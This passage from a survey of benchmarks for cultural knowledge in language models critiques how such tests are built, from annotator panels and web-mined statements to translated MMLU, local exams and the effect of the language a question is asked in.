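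Making a question harder for models doesn't necessarily make it more cultural. CulturALL's annotators could replace a well-known name with an obscure one, such as Hong Kong with the MacLehose Trail, a hiking route there. They could also add conditions or combine two facts, such as the entry rules for both Hong Kong and Bangkok. One of CulturalBench's negated questions asks which of four gestures is *not* a common way for Moroccans to show respect to their grandparents. A model that knows all four gestures can still fail by missing the "not". CulturalBench's filter was mild, since recruits didn't have to write questions the model got wrong. The filter used OpenAI's models, yet GPT-4o still led in most regions.

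In CulturALL, at least, lack of knowledge seems to have been the main obstacle. GPT-5 scored about the same whether it reasoned a little (37.24%) or a lot (37.59%), while web search raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by more than six points.

Filtering out questions that models answer correctly also raises the share of faulty questions. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 draft questions have a wrong accepted answer. Models will fail almost all of these, because the builder marks their correct answers wrong. If they also fail 20% of the 950 sound questions, the filter keeps 190 sound questions and about 50 faulty ones, and the faulty share rises from 5% to about 21%. SimpleQA's builders also chose questions partly because GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 struggled with them, and Zahra and colleagues note that a team that later cleaned up the test found wrong answers and repeated questions. Checking questions by hand matters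 most after filtering, which is when Lin and colleagues did their review.

### Whether a few people can stand for a culture

All these procedures treat a handful of people as representatives of a whole country, and AlKhamissi and colleagues object to this in principle. They argue that what someone says about a tradition shows that person's relationship with it, which depends on class, gender, generation and religion. Someone who left a village at 18 won't describe its weddings in the same way as someone who stayed. Few benchmark builders report enough about their annotators for readers to judge whose views the questions reflect.

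Chiu and colleagues do report it, and their figures support the criticism. Among CulturalBench's annotators for North Africa, 69% were under 30, 53% were students and fewer than 1% were 50 or older. None of the annotators for South Asia was 60 or older. In Northern Europe, only 15% were under 30 and 9% were students. Mostly young people therefore decided which North African questions were accepted, and customs kept mainly by their grandparents had a poor chance of being included. When models score differently on North Africa and Northern Europe, the annotators' ages may explain some of the difference.

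This is a more serious problem than the small size of the panels. The probabilities in the table above assume a random sample. If 90% of young people online would tick an answer but only half the country would, a panel of young people online accepts it 92% of the time. Adding more annotators from the same website would make this error more likely.

AlKhamissi and colleagues say that sources such as Reddit and Wikipedia mostly reflect Western, male, urban people who are used to the internet, and that CulturalBench and BLEnD share this bias. "Male" doesn't quite fit CulturalBench, since 67% of its North African annotators were men but 76% of its southern African ones were women. "Urban" and "online" are much more plausible for people who earn money by answering questions on a website, though Chiu and colleagues didn't record where their annotators lived. For half of BLEnD's 16 places, Myung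 and colleagues couldn't find enough people on such platforms, so they recruited five people for each place directly. They say that the five sometimes came from the same part of the country.

CulturalVQA relied on even fewer people. Each question has one to five answers, depending on how many annotators were available, and 39% have only one or two. For those, what counts as correct may depend on one person's memory.

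AlKhamissi and colleagues also object to treating disagreement as noise. Anthropologists expect people to argue about their customs, and a benchmark that keeps only the customs people agree on leaves those arguments out. Surprisingly, the paper doesn't list CulturalBench among the benchmarks that assume consensus, though its four-out-of-five rule is one of the strictest. AlKhamissi and colleagues want builders to record where people disagree and why, give annotators room to explain and dissent, and let the community decide which disagreements matter. This would tell researchers much more about each custom, but it would be slow to do for 45 countries, and someone would still have to decide how to mark a model's answer.

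CulturalBench keeps some of the disagreement with less effort by letting annotators tick more than one option, so 142 of its final questions have several accepted answers. For example, both chopsticks and a spoon are accepted as utensils that Chinese people usually use. On the hard version, models averaged 49.6% on questions with one right answer and 20.9% on those with several. For people, the gap was only 6.1 points. Chiu and colleagues conclude that models tend to settle on the most typical answer, which fits the seblak example.

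These 142 questions don't cover real disagreement, though, because each accepted answer still needed at least four votes. They capture cases such as nearly everyone using both chopsticks and spoons. Neither the Yoruba nor the Igbo name for the Nigerian drum in CulturalVQA would get four votes from a mixed panel, so the question would be dropped. BLEnD's rule would accept both names, but it wouldn't test whether the model knows which group uses which name. That requires separate panels, like those that Madhusudan and colleagues set up for five Indian regions.

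*The GaoYao Benchmark* (Liu, Zhao et al., 2026) describes a collection of 182,300 test items in 26 languages, most of them from existing tests of subjects such as translation and mathematics. The part on everyday culture, SuperBLEnD, extends BLEnD from 16 cultures to 34. For the 18 new cultures, local experts answered a selection of BLEnD's questions from their own experience, and reviewers discarded about 41% of the raw data as invalid or offensive. Like BLEnD, SuperBLEnD accepts several answers to a question, and it keeps every valid answer the experts gave. For example, both "beer" and "carbonated drinks" are correct for what people drink in Malaysian nightclubs.

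When a question accepts several answers, wrong options are harder to write. Liu and colleagues, for example, had to rule out Pepsi as a wrong option beside beer because it is a carbonated drink. BLEnD's multiple-choice questions also needed these time-consuming checks, since a popular answer in one country is often true in another.

Liu and colleagues tested more than 20 models and found large differences between regions of the world. Huawei's openPangu model was near the top both in mathematics and on the cross-cultural questions, so they suggest that training in logic may help a model understand cultures. One model is weak evidence for this, particularly since most of the researchers work at Huawei.

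A reply of "not applicable" can be as informative to a benchmark builder as any other answer. If people in one country say that a question about school lunches doesn't apply to them, perhaps because children go home at noon, a well-informed model should say so too. BLEnD records such replies, but Myung and colleagues needed multiple-choice questions that apply in every country, so they left out any template that even one annotator in any country had marked "not applicable". As a result, these questions can't test whether a model recognises that a custom is absent.

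BLEnD's annotators gave about one "don't know" reply per question on average, but 1.9 in Northern Nigeria and 0.4 in South Korea. These replies were most common for questions about sport and holidays. The templates probably fit life in South Korea better than life in Northern Nigeria, even though people from both places helped write them.

BLEnD's published data also include the number of people who gave each answer. Researchers could use these counts to give a model more credit for a common answer than for a rare one, or to test whether its answers reflect disagreement about a custom. With five annotators per question, each person counts for 20 percentage points, so researchers would need many more annotators for these shares to mean much.

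## Questions generated from web pages, databases and language models

Asking several people about every question is slow. For CulturalBench, Chiu and colleagues had to collect about nine answers from annotators for each question they kept. Many researchers therefore automate most of the process. Programs pick web pages or database entries, extract statements of the form "in group X, practice Y is common", turn these into questions and filter out the bad ones. People then check a sample. This lets researchers cover peoples that no recruitment website reaches, but the questions depend on what others have written down and, increasingly, on how a language model interprets it.

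### From a web page to a question

CANDLE, the collection that supplied CulturalVQA's pictures, kept only a small fraction of the text it drew on. Nguyen, Razniewski and colleagues (2022), in *Extracting Cultural Commonsense Knowledge at Scale*, started with about eight billion sentences from English web pages. To collect statements about food, they kept the 300 million sentences that mention one of 196 countries. They then used simple grammatical rules to remove personal experiences and remarks about single restaurants, which left 13 million. A language model tested whether each sentence implied "This text is about food", and 769,000 passed. The researchers grouped sentences with the same meaning into 42,000 clusters, had GPT-3 summarise each cluster in one sentence, and kept the best 8,800. The process took about 12 hours on a large computing cluster, after two days of preparation.

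Each cluster's rank depends on the average of four scores: how often its statement occurs, how specific it is, how clearly it concerns the subject, and how distinctive it is. A statement is distinctive if few similar ones occur for other countries, so the ranking favours statements that set a country apart.

Fung, Zhao and colleagues (2024) introduced a test called CultureAtlas in *No Culture Left Behind*. They looked up Wikipedia pages on subjects such as holidays, marriage and table manners for every country, followed links up to two steps away, and added versions in the country's main language. The 41,000 pages contained 907,000 sentences, of which 127,000 were kept as general statements about a culture. The test has 10,000 statements, which a model must judge true or false. A language model wrote the false ones. GPT-4 then removed any that sounded absurd, and a web check removed any that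 a page supported. One true statement is that married people in southern China give red envelopes to the unmarried at New Year. The false statement paired with it is that Chinese students give their teachers red envelopes with thank-you notes at the end of each term.

Five judges passed 93% of the finished true statements and 92% of the false ones, but they checked only ten random samples from each processing step. They came from places such as the United States, China, Korea and India, while the dataset covers 193 countries. One of Fung and colleagues' examples of a false statement is that Indians commonly mix rice with chutney, which many people in southern India do. Even if the pass rates are right, a model with perfect knowledge would disagree with about 7% of the labels. ChatGPT, the best model tested, had an F-score of 93.1% (a combined measure of how many true statements it found and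 how often it was right about them), so the test had little room left to show whether a better model knew more.

*CultureSynth* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), from a team at Alibaba, takes its subjects from five library classifications, including the Dewey system and its Chinese and Japanese counterparts, merged into 12 topics and 130 subtopics. For each of seven languages, GPT-4 wrote finer topics and, on average, more than 1,000 keywords. A program looked up each keyword on sites such as Wikipedia, in English and the local language. Language models then discarded irrelevant pages, picked out facts and wrote questions with answers, producing 19,360 pairs.

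Two native speakers per language checked 120 of these question-answer pairs. On average, they found 95.8% of the questions clear and 98.8% of the answers good, but only 83.9% of the questions culturally relevant, with 95% for Spanish, 71% for Arabic and 67% for Korean. Library classifications cover all of human knowledge, including medicine and technology, so some of the questions probably have the same answer everywhere. Zhang and colleagues manually verified the 4,149 pairs they released, which should have removed most of these questions. Without that step, a Korean test made the same way could be one-third general knowledge. The answer scores may also overstate accuracy, because the annotators compared the answers with the source text and could pass any that repeated its mistakes.

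The same limit applies to benchmarks based on the Cultural Atlas website, such as NormAd and CultureLens. For CultureLens, Arif and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4-Pro break each country's profile into single norms, write a scenario for each, and add one response that follows the norm and one that breaks it. In a scenario set in Indonesia, a host who receives a wrapped present can follow the norm by putting it aside or break it by opening the present at once. Three raters gave the scenarios an average of 4.79 out of 5 for how well they reflected the norms, but the study did not ask Indonesians whether they wait to open presents.

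A model that writes questions from a web page is unlikely to correct the page's errors. When Arif and colleagues gave three models a country together with the opposite of its documented norm, the models chose the documented behaviour 29% to 44% of the time, compared with 76% to 87% when given the country alone. These models were fairly small and were answering questions rather than writing them, so a stronger model might catch more errors when drafting them.

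### Starting from a database

A program can generate questions from a database without having to find facts in prose. For *WorldCuisines*, Winata, Hudi and colleagues (2024) listed 2,414 dishes from English Wikipedia, and volunteers recorded each dish's country, category, description and pictures. Other volunteers translated the question templates into 30 languages and dialects. A program combined dishes, pictures and templates into 1,152,000 questions about a dish's name or where it comes from. Adding a language requires only translating the templates and place names.

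The size of WorldCuisines is a poor guide to how precisely it measures knowledge of food. About 94% of the questions are for training models. The larger test set has 60,000 questions, but each of its four tasks uses only about 500 pictures, with 30 questions per picture. A model that recognises a dish in one language will often recognise it in others, so the margin of error for each task is closer to the margin for 500 questions (about four points either way) than for 15,000 (under one point). The smaller test set has just 100 pictures per task.

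The questions are still hard. GPT-4o, the best of the 18 models in 2024, identified 88% of the dishes when given five options but only 22% when given none. When the prompt included a misleading remark about the cuisine of a restaurant the user had visited the day before, these figures fell to 82% and 15%.

*MAKIEval* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) asks a model for short texts instead of posing questions. It requests a text about, say, a person from China having dinner, 500 times for each combination of language, country and subject. The test covers 13 languages, 19 countries and regions, and six subjects, including food, clothing and books. GPT-4o-mini picks out the dishes or book titles, and a program matches them to Wikidata, a public database that gives each thing one number across languages, so the Chinese and English names for Peking duck count as the same dish.

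Zhao and colleagues calculate four scores from the matches. Granularity is higher for "Kung Pao chicken" than for "stir-fry". Diversity is the number of different items, and specificity is the share of items from the country in the prompt. Consensus between two languages is the number of items that appear in both divided by the number that appear in either.

Models generally did best in English. The database could explain part of this, since a dish with no Arabic name in Wikidata may go unmatched when a model writes about it in Arabic. Zhao and colleagues had planned to include Hausa and Yoruba, but dropped them because the open models' texts were so poor. A poor result in these languages would have been worth reporting, but the method can only compare texts that mention things it can recognise.

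Stepanyan, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Cultural Resources for Improving Generative Models*, combined three sources to build SCALE, a repository of dishes, garments, festivals, landmarks and other named items from 29 countries. They started with items from Wikidata, then asked Gemini 1.5 Pro for 30 items that Wikidata lacked, repeating the request ten times for each country and subject. People in nine countries then contributed items on food, clothing and holidays, adding about 200 per subject that the other two sources had missed. Landmarks and historical events nonetheless make up about 90% of the data.

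To save money, Stepanyan and colleagues had people check only the 30% of Gemini's items with the least search traffic, assuming that invented items would be rare online. This should catch most inventions, but a famous dish credited to the wrong country would get through. The check was also lenient, since an item was kept if any one of three people from the country approved it. If each of them wrongly approved a bad item 20% of the time, about half of the bad items would survive (1 − 0.8³ = 49%). The team chose this rule to keep customs known only in one region, which CulturalBench's four-out-of-five vote may well exclude.

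### Thin coverage

Fung and colleagues argue that nobody could recruit competent annotators for thousands of peoples, and they are probably right. CultureAtlas has statements about 2,557 ethnolinguistic groups, but the number about each group reflects the interests of Wikipedia's editors. There are 70 statements about the Hittites, who disappeared about 3,000 years ago, and 69 about the Etruscans, compared with 58 about the Javanese and 38 about the Igbo.

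Coverage is just as uneven across countries. The table shows, for each country, the number of CultureAtlas pages with statements about places within it and the number of dishes in WorldCuisines.

| Country | Pages, Fung and colleagues | Dishes, Winata and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,452 | 216 |
| India | 847 | 129 |
| Japan | 388 | 182 |
| Indonesia | 364 | 143 |
| Ghana | 30 | 13 |
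| Burundi | 13 | 1 |
| Jamaica | 0 | 32 |
| Syria | 0 | 38 |

The rules for selecting pages explain some of the gaps. Winata and colleagues left out any dish without its own page on English Wikipedia, and they acknowledge that this limits their coverage of some regions. Rwanda and Madagascar, like Burundi, have one dish each. The zeros for Jamaica and Syria probably come from a fault in the page search or in how a model assigned statements to places, since neither country lacks articles. A team that recruits people would notice if it had found nobody from a country, but an automatic procedure can drop a whole country without anyone noticing.

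Thin coverage of a country can also make a model look better than it is. In Fung and colleagues' test, ChatGPT scored 93.6% on rich countries like France and Japan and 92.1% on poorer ones like Laos and Bhutan. In BLEnD, whose answers came from people, the gap between the United States and Ethiopia was many times larger. The gaps aren't directly comparable because the tests differ in format, language and models, but the kind of source probably matters too. If Wikipedia has only a few facts about a country, the test can ask only about those, and they are the ones a model is most likely to have learned.

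### Testing models on text they have read or written

Tests built from Wikipedia or other web pages have the same weakness as those built from UNESCO's descriptions, because models have probably trained on the same text and may remember it. These tests still have some use, since users may well ask about things on Wikipedia, but a high score is no evidence that the model knows things few people have written about.

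The problem is worse when a language model supplies the facts as well. In *LLMs as Cultural Archives*, Tonga, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write if–then statements about daily life in five countries, for example about what an Indonesian looking for breakfast does next. They collected more than 37,000 in English and almost 17,000 in the local languages. Two native speakers from each country judged whether sampled statements were correct and specific to the country. For Egypt, 89% of the English statements were correct and 57% were specific. In Modern Standard Arabic, 83% were correct but only 13% were specific, because GPT-4o mostly avoided mistakes by writing things that are true almost anywhere.

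A benchmark made from the Arabic statements would contain little about Egypt. GPT-4o would probably do well on it, and other models trained on similar text would also have an advantage. An experiment by Nguyen and colleagues suggests that giving the model source text reduces this problem. GPT-3 correctly answered 77% of 500 quiz questions about cultures without added text, 75% when given statements it had written earlier, and 81% when given statements from CANDLE, which come from the web. The web statements contained facts that GPT-3 lacked or couldn't recall, while its own statements apparently didn't.

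Retrieval doesn't fully make up for gaps in the question writer's knowledge. In CultureSynth, the facts come from retrieved pages but GPT-4 chose the keywords, so a custom missing from those keywords gets no question even if Wikipedia has a long article about it. The same concern applies to the SCALE repository, which Stepanyan and colleagues used to count which countries' items GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro mention when a question names no country, such as what dishes to recommend to a friend who is a chef. Items from the United States came up far more often than any other country's, and items from Indonesia, Ghana and Morocco hardly ever did. The bias towards the United States is probably real, but the count would have missed any mention of a Moroccan garment that neither Wikidata nor an earlier Gemini model had listed.

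Models also do some of the judging. In CultureSynth, GPT-4o compared each model's answers with those of a baseline model, and its own answers ranked first, with a share of wins 76 points above its share of losses. Self-preference doesn't explain the ranking, because GPT-4o still came first when Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison with one of Alibaba's own models as judge. The two judges agreed on 85% of individual comparisons. Both could still favor long, fluent answers.

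### Whether mined statements are stereotypes

Zhou and colleagues have a more basic objection to work that mines text about groups for statements of the form "in group X, belief Y is widely accepted", citing CANDLE and CultureAtlas as examples. They say such work "can only learn stereotypes", an objection that would stand even if every statement were accurate.

The argument rests on a distinction from linguistics between how a group speaks and what people believe about its speech. Someone who calls a fizzy drink "pop" may reveal that they come from the American Midwest. Americans' remarks that Midwesterners say "pop" show what Americans believe about Midwestern speech. When people write about a group, they record their beliefs about it, so a program that collects their statements gathers evidence of how the writers see the group, and only indirect evidence of the group itself.

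Zhou and colleagues follow the linguist William Labov in using "stereotype" to mean a feature that people comment on, so a stereotype can be true. They say stereotypes can be useful because they usually come from real habits. But a collection of them will miss habits that nobody comments on, and a reputation can outlast the habit it came from. People still describe "authentic" Pittsburghers as unpretentious sports lovers, an image from the city's days as a centre of industry, though many residents now work in hospitals and universities.

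CANDLE shows how everyday habits can be left out. Nguyen and colleagues print five of its statements on Chinese clothing beside five that GPT-3 wrote. CANDLE's are about red wedding dresses, white at funerals, new clothes for New Year, opera costumes and the yellow that only emperors could wear. GPT-3's include jeans and T-shirts, and coats and scarves in winter. The researchers regard GPT-3's statements as failures because they aren't specific to China, yet they describe what people in China wear on most days. CANDLE leaves out such clothing partly because it ranks statements by distinctiveness, not only because of its source text.

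MAKIEval's specificity score has a similar effect. A model gets full marks if every Chinese character in its text eats Peking duck, but loses some if an American character reads *Pride and Prejudice*, although many Americans read Jane Austen. The diversity score partly offsets this by counting repeated items only once.

The objection is weaker for other kinds of statement. CultureAtlas includes the fact that people in Barbados drive on the left. A writer may have mentioned it because it surprises visitors, but it is a matter of law and its truth doesn't depend on anyone's view of Barbadians. The same goes for the ingredients of a dish or the date of a festival. Statements about manners and character are much more vulnerable to the objection. CultureLens treats it as a true norm that people in Thailand generally avoid criticising others directly, and marks a model down if it suggests pointing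 out a colleague's errors openly. That is a common description of Thais, but it may not fit a particular Thai office.

Having people from the group check the statements only partly answers the objection. It removes claims that insiders find wrong, which CANDLE's checks couldn't do reliably because its raters were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, most of whom live in the United States or India. But checkers can only judge the statements they are given, so they can't add the habits that nobody wrote about. They may also share the outsiders' image of their own group, so a panel of Pittsburghers might well approve the description of Pittsburgh.

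Asking people to add items works better, as SCALE's community contributions show. How they are asked also matters, because people who try to list what is typical of their country also describe its reputation. The objection is therefore relevant to human-written benchmarks such as CulturalVQA, whose annotators looked for questions that outsiders would find hard. BLEnD's annotators instead answered ordinary questions about everyday life, some of them on topics, such as snacks for preschool children, that few people would think to mention when describing their country.

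## School exams, translated tests and questions first written in the local language

Exam boards have already written many questions that suit a benchmark, with one accepted answer and usually a fixed set of options. Specialists have checked the answers, so using these questions costs much less than recruiting people to write new ones. Builders can translate an existing English collection, gather exams from each country in its own language, or ask native speakers to write new factual questions from local sources. They must also choose which language to ask the questions in, and this choice affects scores too.

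### An English test in 42 languages

MMLU, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released in 2020, has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. Developers who wanted a similar test in other languages usually translated MMLU. One team had ChatGPT translate it into 26 languages, and OpenAI paid professionals to translate it into 14. But a Nepali translation still has questions about American accounting rules.

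In *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) measured how much of the test depends on such knowledge. They drew 2,850 questions, 50 from each subject, and asked 200 annotators to label whether answering correctly required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. At least three annotators judged each question, and a label counted if at least half of them chose it. The researchers classed questions with any of these labels as culturally sensitive and the rest as culturally agnostic.

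By this rule, 792 questions, or 28%, are culturally sensitive. More than half of these need only geographical knowledge, about a third need only cultural knowledge, and very few depend on dialect. Of the questions that annotators linked to a single culture, 86.5% concern Western culture, 4% South Asian and 1.1% African. Of those linked to a single region, 64.5% concern North America and 20.4% Europe.

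The 28% comes from a sample that weights every subject equally. The full test has many more questions on some subjects than on others, so its share may well differ. All 50 sampled questions on moral scenarios count as sensitive, largely because the instructions tell the model to judge by "moral standards in the US".

The 14 models that Singh and colleagues tested in 2024 scored higher on the sensitive questions than on the agnostic ones. The large open models, for example, averaged 66.8% and 61.6%. The gap probably comes more from the subjects covered than from culture. More than half of the sensitive questions come from the humanities, while 45% of the agnostic ones are on science, technology or mathematics, where those models scored lower. In a smaller version with equal numbers of both kinds, the agnostic questions were easier.

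Singh and colleagues also argue that cultural questions change how models rank. They compared each model's rank on the whole sample with its rank on the culturally agnostic questions and on the culturally sensitive ones. On average, 3.4 models per language changed rank on the agnostic questions and 5.7 on the sensitive ones. However, the agnostic questions make up 72% of the sample, so rankings based on them were bound to stay closer to the overall ranking. A random 28% of the questions would also have changed more models' ranks than the other 72%.

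Global MMLU provides an improved translation as well as labels. The researchers started with Google Translate, and native speakers then corrected part of the result in many of the languages, changing 37% of the questions they reviewed. Sixteen languages still rely on machine translation. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored higher on the machine-translated Yoruba questions than on the human translation. Singh and colleagues think this is because much of the Yoruba text the models learned from was machine-translated.

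### Exams from each country

*Multilingual European Language Models* (2025), a survey of benchmarks, describes labelling a translated test as one way to deal with its cultural bias. The other is to start from local exams, as Romanou, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) did in *INCLUDE*. Native speakers and regional associations helped them collect school and university exams, licensing tests for professions such as medicine and law, and official tests such as driving licence exams. Programs extracted the questions from PDFs and web forms. Native speakers then checked them against the originals, corrected mistakes and removed questions that needed a picture or table.

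Adding questions from older collections in languages such as Arabic, Chinese and Persian brought the total to 197,243 questions in 44 languages from 52 countries. Romanou and colleagues recommend comparing models on a sample of 22,635 questions, with at most 550 per language.

Many of these questions have little to do with culture. Romanou and colleagues classed 34.4% as independent of region, such as those on mathematics and physics, and 18.8% as explicitly regional, mostly on laws, regulations and licences. Another 30.4% may depend on the region in less obvious ways, such as those on business practice. Only 16.4% were classed as cultural, meaning they cover subjects such as a country's history, language or social norms. To save money, the researchers labelled whole exams instead of single questions, so a question about the French Revolution in an exam on Greek history would count as cultural.

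GPT-4o, the best model Romanou and colleagues tested, answered about 77% of the sample correctly. In every language they could compare except Telugu, it did better on world history exams than on exams about the country or region's own history. This fits the idea that models know less about local history, but the local exams may also be harder, since pupils usually study their own country's history in more detail. Romanou and colleagues acknowledge that difficulty varies between exams, even within one language.

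### Whether a translated test can replace a local one

Collecting local exams would be unnecessary if a translated MMLU led to the same conclusions about models. *Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) tests whether it does, using 29 models, the largest more than 300 times the size of the smallest. It pairs each of seven tests first written in Danish, Estonian, Lithuanian, Norwegian or Swedish with a DeepL translation of MMLU into the same language. Two of the seven tests are parts of INCLUDE.

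They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that two tests put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A tau of 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. The table shows tau for each pair of tests and the share of local questions that are culturally sensitive. The last column shows how much the translated score helps predict the local one, as explained below.

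| Local test | Language | Sensitive questions | Kendall's tau | Extra variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skolprov: university entrance, medical and other licensing exams | Swedish | 14% | 0.89 | 12.8 points |
| National school exams | Estonian | 45% | 0.88 | 2.4 points |
| INCLUDE | Lithuanian | 69% | 0.87 | 7.6 points |
| NRK-Quiz: a public broadcaster's quizzes | Norwegian | 86% | 0.85 | 4.1 points |
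| Citizenship and residence tests | Danish | 95% | 0.82 | 0.9 points |
| INCLUDE | Estonian | 17% | 0.72 | 5.9 points |
| SwedishFacts: people and events in Sweden | Swedish | 98% | 0.51 | 3.5 points (not significant) |

The language model GPT-5.2 labelled the questions as sensitive or agnostic. On a sample of 500, its labels matched the majority label of three native-speaking annotators 91% of the time, and most of its errors were agnostic questions labelled as sensitive. Questions of local origin often don't need local knowledge. By these labels, only 17% of INCLUDE's Estonian questions need it, compared with 69% of its Lithuanian ones.

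Twenty-nine models make 406 pairs. Leaving ties aside, a tau of 0.89 means that the two tests order about 22 of these pairs differently, and 0.51 means about 100. The high values are partly due to the wide range of model sizes, because a model with 70 billion parameters will beat one with half a billion on almost any test. The tests agreed less on the order of the best models. Skolprov and the Swedish MMLU had the same top five, but only one model was in the top three of both, the fewest possible when the top five are the same. A developer choosing between leading models would learn much less from the translated test than a tau of 0.89 suggests.

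Thellmann and colleagues therefore tested whether a model's translated score helps predict its local score beyond what its size and command of the language already predict. They first predicted each model's score on the local test from the logarithm of its number of parameters and its score on Belebele, a reading comprehension test in the same language. They then added its score on the translated MMLU and measured how much the prediction improved.

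For Skolprov, model size and reading ability explained 85.6% of the variation between models, and adding the translated score raised this to 98.4%. For SwedishFacts, the figure rose only from 35.3% to 38.8%, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.24). The gain remained significant for Skolprov, the Estonian school exams, the Lithuanian part of INCLUDE and the Norwegian quiz, whichever family of models the researchers left out. For the Danish tests and the Estonian part of INCLUDE, the gain disappeared when they left out certain families. Thellmann and colleagues conclude that a translated test is a good substitute for a local one when their content overlaps, but a poor one for testing knowledge specific to a country.

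The evidence for the second half of this conclusion comes mainly from SwedishFacts, the only open-ended test of the seven. The other six are multiple choice. Thellmann and colleagues say they can't separate the effect of Swedish content from that of the format. The Norwegian quiz suggests that format may matter a good deal, since 86% of its questions are also sensitive, yet the translated MMLU predicted its scores well. Thellmann and colleagues point out that the Danish tests are multiple choice and still showed only a small gain. But size and reading ability already explained 95% of the variation in the Danish scores, so little was left to explain.

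The SwedishFacts result does not prove that the translation is useless. Its gain of 3.5 points is larger than the 2.4 points for the Estonian school exams, which count as a clear success because their result is much more stable. SwedishFacts differs in that nothing in the analysis predicts it well. Even all three predictors together leave 61% of the variation between models unexplained.

Comparing sensitive with agnostic questions is also inconclusive. Within the translated MMLU, models ranked almost the same on both kinds, with a tau between 0.91 and 0.94 in each language, which is another reason to doubt that the label alone changes rankings much. On the local Swedish questions tau was only 0.63, but this isn't clear evidence of an effect of culture, because Skolprov supplied 467 of the 495 agnostic questions and SwedishFacts 1,264 of the 1,342 sensitive ones. As Thellmann and colleagues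 recognise, this comparison is between two different tests, one consisting mostly of medical and science exams and the other of open-ended questions about Sweden.

### Questions written from local sources

Native speakers can also write factual questions that no exam contains. For *MSQA*, released in July 2026, annotators searched sources in their own languages, including encyclopedias, the National Diet Library of Japan, French legal databases and local forums. They wrote questions with one short answer that doesn't change over time, and gave at least one source for each. Three language models then tried each question five times. If they answered a question correctly too often, a person decided whether to revise, replace or reclassify it. Quality inspectors and another group of native speakers checked the rest.

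The final set has 1,064 questions in 11 languages. The researchers audited the 913 that are not in English and found direct evidence for the answer in English sources for only 43, so translating an English test is very unlikely to have produced this set. The answers are also harder to guess because the model gets no options.

The researchers scored 21 models on a scale from 0 to 100 that combines how many questions a model answers correctly with how often it is right when it attempts an answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 68.7, GPT-5.5 got 55.6 and the weakest model got 26.2. Newer models have come out since. Gemini 3.1 Pro also marked the answers, which could have favoured it, but people agreed with its marking on 98% of a sample of 600 answers, and the rate was the same for its own answers.

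Scores for single languages are harder to interpret. Most models scored lowest in Japanese, but the Japanese questions include more of the hard ones on history and belief. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 11.3 in Chinese, while the previous version, Opus 4.6, scored 43.9. The newer model gave no definite answer to 39% of all the questions, compared with 18% for the older one, so its lower score in Chinese probably reflects more caution rather than less knowledge.

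### The language of the question

Benchmark builders can ask about a local custom or law in the local language or in English, and findings on which works better are mixed. With BLEnD, Myung and colleagues found that models did better in English than in Amharic and other languages with little text online, but did better in the local language when that language had plenty of text online. In one experiment with *MSQA*, translating the questions into English raised the score from 21.1 to 25.5.

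Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, think such results conflict because a raw score combines two effects. A model may recall local facts more easily when asked in the local language, but it usually understands English better. If the second effect is stronger, the model scores higher in English, which hides the first effect. The team, mostly at the École Polytechnique in France, tried to separate the two effects with 79 models and 13 languages. They used general questions (the culturally agnostic ones from Global MMLU) and local questions (mainly from national exam collections and INCLUDE). They asked both kinds in English and in the local language.

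The two sets of questions differ in difficulty, so subtracting percentages would be misleading. Zhang and colleagues used a standard model from educational testing, in which the chance of a correct answer depends on the difference between ability θ and the question's difficulty b:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

Each language model has four abilities, one for each combination of question type and language. The difficulty of a question stays the same when it is translated. The researchers then calculated three gaps:

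- General gap = θ(general, local language) − θ(general, English)
- Local gap = θ(local, local language) − θ(local, English)
- Knowledge gap = local gap − general gap

The general gap measures how much worse a model handles the local language. Subtracting it from the local gap should leave the advantage of using the local language to recall local knowledge. The table shows the averages, with the languages grouped by how much digital text and data they have.

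| Languages | General gap | Local gap | Knowledge gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telugu, Nepali | −1.22 | −0.27 | 0.95 |
| Bengali, Greek | −0.95 | −0.26 | 0.70 |
| Hindi, Persian, Korean, Polish, Dutch | −0.76 | −0.07 | 0.68 |
| Arabic, Japanese, Chinese, French | −0.54 | +0.22 | 0.77 |

If a model has a 70% chance of answering a question correctly in English, its chance in Telugu or Nepali would be about 41% for a general question and about 64% for a local one. English is ahead in a raw comparison for both kinds of question, but the loss on local questions is much smaller than the model's weak Telugu or Nepali would suggest.

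The knowledge gap was positive in 98% of the combinations of model and language in Zhang and colleagues' main results. Even without the correction, the strongest commercial models, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, usually did better on the local questions when asked in the local language, because their performance drops less outside English. Models built in the region concerned, such as Chinese models asked in Chinese, also did better in the local language.

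The calculation assumes that switching from English to the local language lowers scores equally for both kinds of question, which may not be true. The general questions were written in English and then translated, while the local questions were written in the local language and Claude Sonnet 4 translated them into English. If translation makes a question slightly harder, or if a model has seen the original online, the general gap will be too negative and the local gap too positive. Both errors would increase the knowledge gap for nearly every model and language.

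Native speakers rated the English translations of the local questions, and Zhang and colleagues dropped the poor ones, which should reduce the problem but not remove it. Almost half of the general questions also concern science, technology or mathematics, where a weak command of technical vocabulary may lower scores more. The advantage of the local language is therefore plausible, but its size is uncertain. Tests like Skolprov could help check this, because most Skolprov questions are general but were first written in Swedish. If scores on these questions were still clearly lower in Swedish than in English, the language in which questions were first written could not explain much of the gap on general questions.

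The safest course for benchmark builders is to ask each question in both English and the local language, as BLEnD does. A model that reads the local language poorly may miss questions it could answer in English, while a strong model may recall more in the local language.

### What exams leave out

The local questions in *The Masked Advantage* come mostly from exams, so its results may not carry over to knowledge of everyday habits. Exams cover what states want pupils to learn, what professions require of their members, or what authorities expect of drivers and new citizens. Denmark's citizenship test, for instance, is about Danish society, history and democratic values. A model could pass it without knowing how late a guest can politely arrive at a Danish birthday party, because exams don't cover such manners, which children learn at home.

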